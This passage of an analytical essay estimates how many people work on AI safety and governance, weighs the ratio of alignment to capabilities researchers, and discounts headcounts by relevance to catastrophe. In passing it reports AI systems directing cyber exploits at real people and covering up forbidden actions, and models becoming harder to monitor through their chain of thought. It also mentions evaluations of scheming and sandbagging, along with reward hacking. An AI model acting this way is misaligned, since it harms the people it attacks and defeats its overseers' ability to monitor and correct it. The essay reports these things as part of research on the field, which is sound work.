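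In 2022, one more person would have added about 1.2% to the non-technical workforce or 0.4% to the technical one. By 2025, those figures had fallen to 0.20% and 0.17%. If returns are logarithmic, neglectedness alone made an additional person in governance more than three times as valuable as one in technical research in 2022, but about 25% more valuable in 2025, or about 60% more with the adjustments above.

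### Who is missing

The member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, while many people who work on safety are employed elsewhere. Some university researchers work on safety full-time without using the label, and others split their week between safety and ordinary work on language models. The count also included people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but this reader expected the undercounting to be larger. McAleese agreed that he had used the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

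University groups account for only about 130 of the 604 technical FTEs, which may be too low. In a March 2024 reply on the EA Forum, McAleese extrapolated his first count to about 580 people but added that the real number could be much higher, because academia had probably grown faster than the new nonprofits. The technical table's coverage of China is even less complete. It lists one research group there, with ten people at Peking University, and leaves out at least one Beijing institute with "safety" in its name.

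McAleese counts governance staff at some AI companies but not others. He lists 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the same as in 2022, when he marked both figures as low-confidence guesses. He has no governance entry for Anthropic or Elon Musk's xAI. The Leverhulme researcher saw a case for including all such teams or none, and McAleese promised to add more of them. His table puts 90 people on technical teams at four companies, which may well be an undercount. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

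The count also leaves out small policy groups. One reader was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations, and another thought dozens of organisations doing at least some safety work were missing. Most of the known errors in the technical count make the total too low. The non-technical count omits small groups focused narrowly on AI risk but includes much of the staff of broad institutes that mostly work on other things, so it is harder to tell whether a better count would be higher or lower.

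### The estimate of several thousand

80,000 Hours now uses Qureshi's much larger estimate of a few thousand people. Qureshi says McAleese's total of 1,100 may be too low because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Even a few thousand is only about the staff of one large environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate but notes that not all of these people work on the danger of AI systems seeking power.

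The academics, company staff and officials whom McAleese missed must account for part of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand. A wider range of risks probably accounts for another part. Qureshi's list of the most worrying challenges includes AI-enabled bioweapons, small groups seizing power, great-power war and the welfare of AI systems themselves, and specialists in some of these would not appear in a list of AI safety organisations. The difference in units may also matter, because McAleese counted FTEs while 80,000 Hours refers to people. Four researchers who each spend a quarter of their time on AI risk are one FTE but might be counted as four people. 80,000 Hours published no table or method for the new figure, so it is impossible to work out how much each of these contributes.

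It also gave no split between technical and governance work. If the true total is 3,000, McAleese's count leaves out about 1,900 people, far more than he found in either area. Technical workers would outnumber governance workers by about five to one if all the missing people did technical work, while governance workers would lead by four to one if they all worked in governance. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing people could easily change which area looks more neglected.

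There is some reason to expect the numbers to tilt towards the technical side. Using an estimate that included academia, Hilton got nearly six technical people for each person in governance, and readers most often said that safety researchers in universities and companies were missing from the count. Officials are harder to count. A government may have many people working on AI, and even their managers might struggle to say how many FTEs go to preventing a catastrophe.

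A larger total also affects whether the field as a whole is short of people. In an October 2025 comment on Hilton's post, McAleese suggested that a few thousand full-time equivalents might be the minimum needed, judging by the resources that went into similar problems. If 80,000 Hours is right, the field may already be near that number in people, though probably not in full-time equivalents.

No headcount published in 2026 appears to separate the two areas. Qureshi's estimate is a single total, and Olson's covers AI company staff. If both areas had kept growing at the rates McAleese fitted, there would be roughly 770 technical and 690 non-technical FTEs by December 2026. But those rates are among the weakest numbers in his analysis, and the projection repeats every omission in the tables it starts from.

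## What does the ratio of alignment to capabilities researchers show?

Far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe. This imbalance is weak evidence that one more alignment researcher would be unusually valuable, though many draw that conclusion from it. The value of another alignment researcher depends mainly on how many there already are and on the problem they face.

The best-known early version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). It compares at least 100,000 machine learning researchers with 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. The 300 came from a recent count of full-time technical safety researchers, which Aschenbrenner found plausible, if generous. He had less evidence for the 100,000, which he guessed from the attendance of about 30,000 at a single machine learning conference in 2021.

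He also estimated that OpenAI had about 7 people on scalable alignment out of 400 staff, DeepMind had 10 to 20 out of more than 1,000, and Anthropic had 20 to 30 on alignment and interpretability out of just over 100. He didn't think OpenAI was negligent because, as he understood it, the company wanted to hire more alignment researchers but could find few good ones.

Aschenbrenner found the state of alignment research more alarming than the number of researchers, because he saw hardly anyone with a plan that might solve the core problem within five years. But the size of the machine learning field gave him some hope, because alignment effort would multiply if even a small part of the field moved to it.

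### Newer measures

In March 2026 Olson estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. These figures come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her newspaper column. OpenAI had around 200 of the safety staff, and xAI reportedly had two or three. According to Mentat, she did not define "safety", so the total may include policy staff and content moderators as well as alignment researchers.

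*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures publications instead of researchers. Its author collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then gave each title to a Google language model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. According to a curve fitted to the results, safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic.

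The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, but Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more, which would lower safety's share of posts even if the same proportion of staff worked on it. The analysis also counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project, and it can't include unpublished work. DeepMind safety researchers whom the author knows said that getting permission to publish had become harder. Publication share is therefore a poor guide to how much effort a company puts into safety.

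Anthropic has published a more direct measure, the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that safety research used about 6% of the compute Anthropic spent on AI research and development during one week in July 2026, and about 12% of the compute for the part of that work that AI systems carried out.

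Anthropic regards the 6% as a low estimate. The figure excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute used to run safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous use. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute could support much more than 6% of the researchers. One week is a small sample, and nobody outside the company had checked the numbers. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor them.

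### Does a worse ratio make alignment researchers more valuable?

The argument from the ratio goes like this:

1. Capabilities work raises the amount of alignment work the world needs.
2. Alignment work has not kept up.
3. One more alignment researcher is therefore unusually valuable.

There is some evidence that alignment work is not catching up. Aschenbrenner's company figures add up to between 37 and 57 people out of about 1,500, or 2.5% to 3.8%. Olson's figure from three years later, 3.4%, is within that range. Her definition of safety was probably much wider than his, so the share working on alignment may well have fallen.

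The claim that capabilities work raises the need for alignment research is harder to assess. Suppose AI companies hire another 100,000 capabilities researchers and nobody new goes into alignment. The ratio worsens from 333:1 to 667:1. But under logarithmic returns, one more alignment researcher is worth k/R, where R is the number of alignment researchers. R is still 300, and the formula doesn't include the number of capabilities researchers. The new hires matter only if they change k or the time left to do the work, by raising the stakes, bringing the deadline closer or making alignment more difficult.

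Higher stakes do support the argument. If the new hires double the expected harm from unaligned AI, k doubles, and so does the value of one more alignment researcher. But the value of a governance worker who could prevent the same harm would also double, so higher stakes are no reason to prefer alignment to governance.

A closer deadline can have the opposite effect. Suppose alignment researchers have done 1,500 person-years of work so far, and 300 of them will continue until dangerous systems arrive in ten years, bringing the total to 4,500. Someone who joins them now adds 10 person-years, an increase of 0.22%. If faster capabilities work brings the date forward to five years from now, the total will be 3,000 person-years and the newcomer will add 5, or 0.17%. Each year of the newcomer's work adds a larger percentage, but they have only half as many years, so their whole contribution is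 a quarter smaller. The contribution of a student who first needs two years of training falls further, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The deadline may be getting closer. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports on an outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. This is a strong reason to worry and a reason for people who can already do alignment research to start now, but it is a weaker reason for a first-year undergraduate to choose alignment.

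Greater difficulty doesn't support the argument either. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each doubling of effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem that may take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 person-years. If more capable systems raise the maximum to 100,000 person-years, each doubling adds only about 7.5 points. If they instead make every possible requirement ten times larger, so that the range is 100 to 100,000, a doubling within the range still adds about 10 points. Extra difficulty makes extra work more valuable mainly when the existing researchers would otherwise have been almost sure to finish in time, and people who cite the ratio don't believe that.

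Perhaps logarithmic returns are the wrong assumption, and alignment is really in a race with capabilities. One simple way to model a race is to let the chance of a good outcome equal alignment's share of all researchers:

P = A / (A + C)

Here A is the number of alignment researchers and C is the number of capabilities researchers. If A is 300 and C is 100,000, P is about 0.3%, and one more alignment researcher raises it by about 0.001 percentage points. If C is 200,000, one more raises it by only about 0.0005 points. Doubling the number of capabilities researchers therefore makes the race harder for the alignment side to win and also roughly halves the difference that each additional alignment researcher makes. Nobody should take these probabilities literally, but the model shows that a desperate situation doesn't necessarily mean an additional researcher has a high marginal value.

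The ratio can also stay the same while marginal value changes a great deal. Taken at face value, the company figures show that safety staff grew six- to tenfold between 2023 and 2026, while their share of all staff barely changed. If returns are logarithmic with a constant k, the value of one more safety employee at those companies would have fallen to between a sixth and a tenth of what it was. The later count used a wider definition of safety, which must account for some of the growth, so the real fall was smaller.

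The same is true of spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If safety research kept a constant share of a budget that quadruples every year, its funding would also quadruple every year, but it would look just as neglected when measured by the ratio.

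### Who counts as a capabilities researcher?

Depending on the comparison group, the imbalance can be about 16 to 1 or more than 800 to 1.

| Safety work | Comparison group | Comparison group per unit of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 300 researchers, 2023 | 100,000 machine learning researchers worldwide | 333 |
| McAleese's 604 technical FTEs worldwide, 2025 | 519,000 AI developers in the United States, 2026 | 859 |
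| Olson's 373 safety staff, 2026 | Other employees of four frontier companies | 28 |
| 6% of Anthropic's research compute, 2026 | The other 94% | 16 |

The 519,000 figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs and then estimated the workforce from employee profiles. The estimate includes people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, but not those who only use AI tools at work. It must still include many people who build products such as fraud detectors and shopping recommendations. Hiring another thousand of them would barely change when dangerous systems arrive or how hard those systems are to align.

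Frontier developers are a better comparison group because their models are the most likely to cause a catastrophe first. But their headcounts are a crude measure of research, since they include lawyers and salespeople. Mentat notes that, days after Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its staff within the year. Its safety share would then look much worse unless the safety teams doubled too, even if most of the new employees were selling software.

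The ratio should arguably also count some capabilities researchers outside the frontier companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest presumably runs existing models, but some of it supports research, and frontier companies can use ideas that other people publish. The right denominator is probably somewhat larger than the frontier companies' research staff and far smaller than the whole machine learning field.

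Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of research. According to IT之家, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic used Claude itself to judge how automated each task was, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. Still, this much automation could speed up a company's research a great deal without any hiring, and safety teams can use the same help. Safety gets about 12% of the compute in AI-run research, compared with 6% overall, so AI labour may be making Anthropic's ratio of safety to capabilities research a little higher than its staff list suggests.

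### Alignment work that companies pay for

AI companies have another reason to do some alignment research themselves, besides customers' demand for models that follow instructions. Aschenbrenner expected society to block the release of a system that seemed likely to escape control, so a company that wanted to sell such a system would need a convincing solution to alignment.

A reputation for safety can also help with recruitment. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract AI researchers. This advantage could be worth a lot of money to a company competing for a few hundred highly sought-after people.

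These motives weaken the argument from the ratio because they make alignment work grow partly as a result of capabilities work. A company that doubles its capabilities staff will have more models to make reliable and more revenue to pay for that work. Someone who takes a safety job there may also be filling a post that the company would have filled anyway, in which case they contribute only the difference between their work and the next candidate's. If the company can't find good candidates, as Aschenbrenner believed of OpenAI, that difference could be large. A donor can add less because the company already has the money.

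The companies' measurements leave out some of this work. Anthropic's 6% excludes anything that helps both safety and capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) recommends the same rule for its proposed public compute reports, which would count any work with a capabilities benefit as capabilities. The rule makes sense for verifying a slowdown, because otherwise a company could relabel its capabilities projects as safety and carry on as before. It works less well for measuring neglectedness, because it counts commercially useful alignment research as capabilities. If a tenth of the compute outside Anthropic's safety category went to work that also helped safety, about 15% of its compute would contribute to safety.

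However, commercial motives are not a dependable source of alignment research. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left. Customers will complain if a model gets their spreadsheets wrong, but they have no way to complain about a model that will misbehave only once it is powerful enough. A company under pressure from competitors can therefore put off work on that problem for a long time without losing sales.

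### A comparable ratio for governance

People who cite the ratio for alignment rarely calculate one for governance, although policy also has to keep pace with AI. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that both societal structures and alignment research can keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI capable of designing its own successors could arrive before most institutions are prepared for it.

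The simplest fair comparison uses the same number of capabilities researchers for both fields. With Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 and McAleese's 2025 figures of 604 people in technical safety and 500 in non-technical work, there are about 166 capabilities researchers for each technical safety worker and 200 for each non-technical one. By this measure governance is slightly further behind. But because both ratios use the same 100,000, they add nothing to a direct comparison of 604 with 500. A large capabilities workforce could make both fields look tiny without giving any reason to choose one over the other.

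The ratio's denominator, the number of capabilities researchers, would matter to this comparison if growth in capabilities created more work for one field than for the other. That depends on the kind of growth. If the same few companies build much more powerful models, alignment probably gets harder, because people can no longer judge the models' work reliably, while a testing law written for those companies might need only modest changes. If many more companies and countries start building powerful models, more of the extra work is in governance. Developers can easily copy a published alignment method, but regulators need more inspectors to cover more sites, and treaties become harder to negotiate as more governments have to sign them.

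No single ratio covers the whole field, because some governance workloads have no fixed relation to the number of capabilities researchers. The workload of an official who reviews developers' safety plans depends on the number of developers and models. An advocate for regulation has to contend with organised opposition, such as a super PAC that began with more than $100 million (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

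Governance can also shrink the capabilities side of the ratio, which alignment research mostly can't. In a reply to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on the EA Forum, one reader doubted that alignment was solvable and drew the opposite lesson from the same numbers, arguing that if only about 100,000 people were driving AI forward, the other eight billion could slow them down. Dean and Larsen propose a modest version of this. In their illustrative figures, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and much of the difference goes to serving customers.

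Slowing AI development could help alignment researchers a lot. In the five-year example above, a law that delayed dangerous systems by one year would give the 300 researchers another 300 person-years, as much as 60 additional people would contribute over the five years. The comparison assumes that the law passes, developers elsewhere don't take the lead, and alignment researchers can make good use of the extra year without access to more advanced models.

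## How much technical safety work is aimed at catastrophic failure?

McAleese counts about 600 people in technical safety, weighting someone who tests whether a model would sabotage its developer the same as someone who stops a chatbot from flattering its users. Both jobs may be worth doing, but they probably don't contribute equally to preventing a catastrophe. Weighted by relevance to catastrophic failure, the work of these 600 people probably equals that of fewer than 600 working on it full-time, even after adding help from academics the count leaves out. How many fewer depends mainly on whether methods developed on today's models will still work on much more capable ones.

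### Weighting the headcount

A quality-adjusted headcount, Q, weights each worker by relevance and productivity:

Q = Σ (sᵢ × pᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of worker i's time that bears on catastrophic risk, and pᵢ is that worker's productivity relative to a typical worker. Someone who spends half their time on relevant work and is twice as productive as a typical worker counts as one worker.

Suppose a list includes 600 full-time technical staff, and 3,000 other people do related work elsewhere. The numbers below are invented. Each weight is s × p.

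| Group | People | Strict weight | Strict total | Generous weight | Generous total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures expected in far more capable systems | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| General methods tested on current models | 350 | 0.3 | 105 | 0.8 | 280 |
| Reliability of current products | 150 | 0.1 | 15 | 0.4 | 60 |
| Related work by people not on the list | 3,000 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.2 | 600 |
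| **Total** | **3,600** | | **250** | | **1,040** |

The 600 nominal FTEs become 250 or 1,040, depending on the weights. The listed staff alone come to 220 or 440, so in this example the total exceeds 600 only because of the unlisted people. Very unequal productivity could also push the total above 600. If 20 of the 100 people in the top row each did ten times as much as a typical worker, that row would rise from 100 to 280. Nobody has good measurements of productivity in this field, so arguments about quality are mostly about s.

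The argument that "most safety work isn't really about catastrophe" is a reason to enter the field only for people whose work would be more relevant than average. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer with weight q adds k × q/Q, where Q is the effective workforce. Under the strict weights, someone who joins the top group adds 1/250, or 0.4%, to the effective workforce, compared with 0.17% on the nominal count. Someone who joins the product group adds only 0.04%. A newcomer of exactly average weight adds the same as under a plain headcount.

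### What safety researchers work on

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the research firm Arb, covers papers and posts from the year to 30 November 2025. It includes only work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, so it leaves out misuse and policy. The reviewers processed every alignment preprint and Alignment Forum post they could find, but spent only about two hours on each entry. Apart from separate lists for each company, the entries contain 772 outputs, with some works appearing under more than one heading. Grouped by subject, they divide like this:

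| Subject | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Training, restricting and monitoring current models | 94 | 12% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Model psychology, such as values and personas | 64 | 8% |
| Several AIs, or AIs within society | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align or supervise other AI | 37 | 5% |
| Goal robustness and related work | 28 | 4% |
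| Better training data | 24 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

Half the outputs are on interpretability and evaluations. Only about 5% are on using AI to align or supervise other AI. That category would include most work on overseeing systems too capable for people to judge, which is close to what Aschenbrenner called scalable alignment.

The evaluations vary widely in how directly they concern catastrophe. Fifty-one of the 183 are under headings for fairly clear routes to one: autonomy, deception, scheming, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), self-replication and weapons of mass destruction. The largest heading, with 57 evaluations, covers various attacks that test how current models behave. Some of these also bear on catastrophic risk, so 51 is a low estimate.

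The website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, matches research agendas to a list of core alignment problems. It lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 under corrigibility, the problem of building a system that accepts correction or shutdown even when this conflicts with its goals. These counts are a poor guide to staff numbers, because one agenda may occupy two people and another several hundred.

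In iterative alignment, one of the large agendas, researchers adjust a model's training, look at how it behaves and adjust the training again. According to the review, post-training teams at most AI companies do this, and more than 500 FTEs work on it "in some sense". McAleese lists only 90 technical staff at four companies, so most of these people can't be in his total. Counting them in full would nearly double his total, but leaving them out assumes that their work does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, which is also hard to believe.

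The review probably under-represents research that is hard to write up because, by its own account, it mostly captured legible work on legible problems. It also contains some errors, so differences of a few outputs between entries are not meaningful. A reader from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, complained that the titles listed for its work were invented, apparently by a language model.

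*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider but less specific view. It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them, about 12%, as safety and reliability research, with the help of a language model. Academics wrote 795 of these and company researchers 383. Despite its title, the study is largely about technical work, because its definition of governance research includes technical safety.

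Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly concentrating on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with what they considered high-risk areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. They think this is far too little and blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

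These figures don't show how much research is aimed at catastrophe, because research done before release can have other purposes. The alignment category covers fine-tuning and training on human or AI feedback, which companies use to make products follow instructions. Behavioural risk, one of the neglected deployment areas, had only about 22 papers, but it includes reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. Reward hacking could be far more dangerous in a more capable system. The study has no category for catastrophic risk, so its 1,178 papers don't give a value for s.

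Training programmes are a better guide than past papers to what the next researchers will do, and more useful to a newcomer, because they show the work that mentors are offering now. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). Garg labelled each one with research themes and treated it as a bet on where the field needs new people.

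A project's research theme is still a poor guide to its aim. SPAR, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. One, at Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and interrupt them before the model acts. It is tagged as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how a network works. A study of how a model adds two numbers could also be tagged as mechanistic interpretability, though its link to catastrophe is much weaker. Another project on the list, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, could help prevent a pandemic but isn't alignment research.

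Funders also affect the mix of safety work. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found $28 million in technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy in roughly the first ten months of 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarking. The analysis took a few hours, and its author classified most grants from their names alone. The evaluation grants may well have been aimed at catastrophic risk, since tests for dangerous abilities can give warning and regulators can require them, but making a model safe takes other work.

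### Reasons to discount the count

Much technical safety work improves current products, which is the simplest reason not to count all of it as work on catastrophic failure. For example, a post-training team may spend months getting a coding assistant to stop deleting files it was told to leave alone. Some of what the team learns may help with later systems, but that isn't why it took on the project.

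Researchers also tend to choose problems that lead to papers. Work that improves a public benchmark score gives a clear result within months. Research on how people could supervise AI smarter than themselves may produce nothing for years, and reviewers may struggle to tell whether the answer is right. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that publishing provides the tight feedback safety research needs, and suggests that vague problems may be keeping excellent researchers away. This is a reasonable argument for publishing more, but it does little for problems that nobody yet knows how to state precisely.

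A more serious reason is that some methods may stop working as models improve. One popular approach is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of deception. The 2025 review lists 17 outputs on this. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the work done in 2025 to improve these monitors may be useful for only a few years.

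Sceptics could also cite a change of direction at two leading interpretability teams. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to problems on which it could measure progress by experiment. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

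This is still safety work, not a retreat into product work. DeepMind's team chose problems that it considered critical to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Lindsey's reasons include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. An engineer who finds out why a model did that is studying a current product, but people fear exactly this behaviour from more capable models. Work like this deserves a high s, although a crude sorting would count it as work on current models.

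### Does work on current models carry over?

People who experiment on today's models reply that they can't test systems that don't exist yet, and that a method that works on several existing systems might be worth more than an untested theory. If such methods carry over to future systems, the people developing them deserve a weight near 1, even when they are studying a chatbot.

Teaching a model to behave well in one situation can evidently improve its behaviour in quite different ones, but this depends on how developers teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. The most obvious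 method, training directly on cases like those in the test, improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether fixes carry over to larger models. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one alignment failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a target model in runs of about 30 minutes on one chip. Across ten failures, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target.

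That is good evidence of transfer, but only for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they are measurable, and contrast them with tasks such as scalable oversight, where no benchmark can show whether a fix has worked. People may also still be able to check the work of a model 4.7 times larger.

The same experiment gives a reason to expect less from adding another human researcher to these problems. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't improve the results. Eight hours is short for a research project, so this doesn't show that people are useless here, but it does suggest that extra human effort will lose its value soonest on measurable failures.

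Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This deserves a good deal of weight because it comes from a company that relies heavily on such training. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which sets out its author's intuitions about the field, is more optimistic about the trend. It says that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. It also lists robustness against deliberate attack as a problem not yet fully solved.

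Work on current models deserves a weight above zero, because training on one kind of situation has changed behaviour in another. These results don't justify a weight of 1, since none of the experiments tested whether the methods keep working on systems that people can't reliably evaluate.

### Academics outside the safety field

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post by a doctoral student, argues by contrast that people who call AI safety neglected overlook a great deal of useful work by academics who don't think of themselves as safety researchers. For example, a system that breaks when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and less safe, so an academic who improves its robustness to make it more useful may also help align later systems.

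The post turns this into a formula for the fraction of academic AI work that is relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work devoted to capabilities, and S is the share devoted to short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. Multiplying SR, the share of work relevant to long-term safety, by the number of academics gives the number of relevant workers. The post estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, and assumes that their relevant work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at long-term safety.

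The estimate is very sensitive to the overlaps, CS and SL, which are guesses that nobody has measured. If there are 90,000 academics and C is 90%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, then SR is 0.65%, or 585 people, which falls to 117 after the 80% discount. Doubling both CS and SL more than triples the final figure, to 396.

The post's author was unsure of the exact figures but confident that academia's contribution was notable, and concluded that it was at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated safety field's. As a rough check, the post lists nine kinds of mainstream academic work that bear on alignment. They include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it.

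Readers thought this was too generous. One pointed out that the nine examples covered about two decades, while the post itself named two seemingly more important ideas that the dedicated field produced in a single recent year. The same reader expected alignment to need very focused attention, and guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. Another compared the argument to saying that animal welfare isn't neglected because so many academics study animals. A third expected general AI research to help less over time, since a growing field spreads in more directions, most of them away from alignment.

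Universities have become more involved since 2020. The six in Strauss and colleagues' study produced about twice as many safety and reliability papers as the five companies. But that total includes research on bias, where universities are far more prominent than companies, so it doesn't show that academics have taken up the problems the post was about.

### Which correction is better supported?

Both corrections depend on whether ordinary work on current systems helps with much more capable ones. If it does, most of the listed staff should count nearly in full, and academics and post-training teams add a lot to the total. If it doesn't, the listed staff should be discounted heavily, and academics and post-training teams add very little. An estimate that heavily discounts the safety field because its methods won't transfer therefore can't consistently add thousands of academics on the assumption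 that their methods will.

We can roughly compare the two using the sceptical reader's guess that the dedicated field does 70% of the value-weighted work. On that guess, outsiders increase the field's effective size by about 43%, so the combined total would be 604 if McAleese's 604 people had an average weight of 0.7. About 494 of them are in his categories for interpretability, evaluations, language-model safety and miscellaneous work, which is mostly empirical. If the other 110 count in full, the average weight for those 494 would have to be about 0.63.

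That looks too high. It would mean that nearly two thirds of this work bears on catastrophic failure in systems more capable than today's, even though Anthropic's interpretability team says alignment training often generalises poorly. An average weight of 0.5 for all 604 gives a total of about 430, including outsiders. The evidence therefore favours the discount over the addition, but only moderately, because the 70% is one person's guess from 2020.

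Counting post-training staff at AI companies could still reverse this. If 500 of them are counted with a weight of 0.1, they add 50 and the total stays well below 604. With a weight of 0.5, they add 250 and the total rises to about 680. The lower weight seems more plausible for staff who mostly correct particular failures in particular products, because training directly on the test cases did not carry over to other situations in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments. That weight would be too low for a team that teaches a model general principles and then checks its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

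The discount should also be smaller for catastrophic risk as a whole than for alignment alone. Testing whether a current model can help make a pathogen, or building the filter that stops it, addresses a danger that could arise with models already in use, so this work deserves a high weight even if none of it carries over to later systems. The discount is largest for the narrow problem of aligning systems that people can no longer supervise, where the field is much less crowded than the nominal count suggests. Anyone who uses this to argue that alignment is more neglected than governance has to weight the 500 people working on governance in the same way.

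## Does ethics, industry and national-security policy work reduce the shortage?

AI policy work that mainly aims at other goals, such as fairness, commerce or national security, somewhat reduces the shortage of people working against misuse. It does much less to reduce the shortage of people working on loss of control or a seizure of power. Adjusting McAleese's count of 489 non-technical people for the purposes of their organisations leaves the equivalent of roughly 360 to 400 people, a reduction similar to the one on the technical side.

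### A test for counting adjacent work

Suppose a consumer lawyer spends a year on a law that would make AI developers report serious incidents. The lawyer is worried about chatbots that harm children, but the reports would also alert officials to a model that broke out of a test. Does that year count as catastrophic-risk governance? It should if it makes a rule, institution or agreement that lowers catastrophic risk more likely, and it should count in proportion to what a year of dedicated work would have achieved:

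w = (Δp × b for the adjacent worker) / (Δp × b for a dedicated worker)

Here Δp is the change in the chance that the rule comes into force, and b is how much the rule would lower the risk. If the lawyer raises the chance of an incident-reporting law by 0.1 percentage points and a dedicated advocate would have raised it by 0.4, the lawyer's weight w is 0.25. If the lawyer's version of the law also catches only half as many dangerous incidents as the advocate's, w falls to 0.125.

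How the work affects other people's work matters too. There are four possibilities:

- A substitute does a job that dedicated staff would otherwise have to do, so it adds to the workforce R at its weight.
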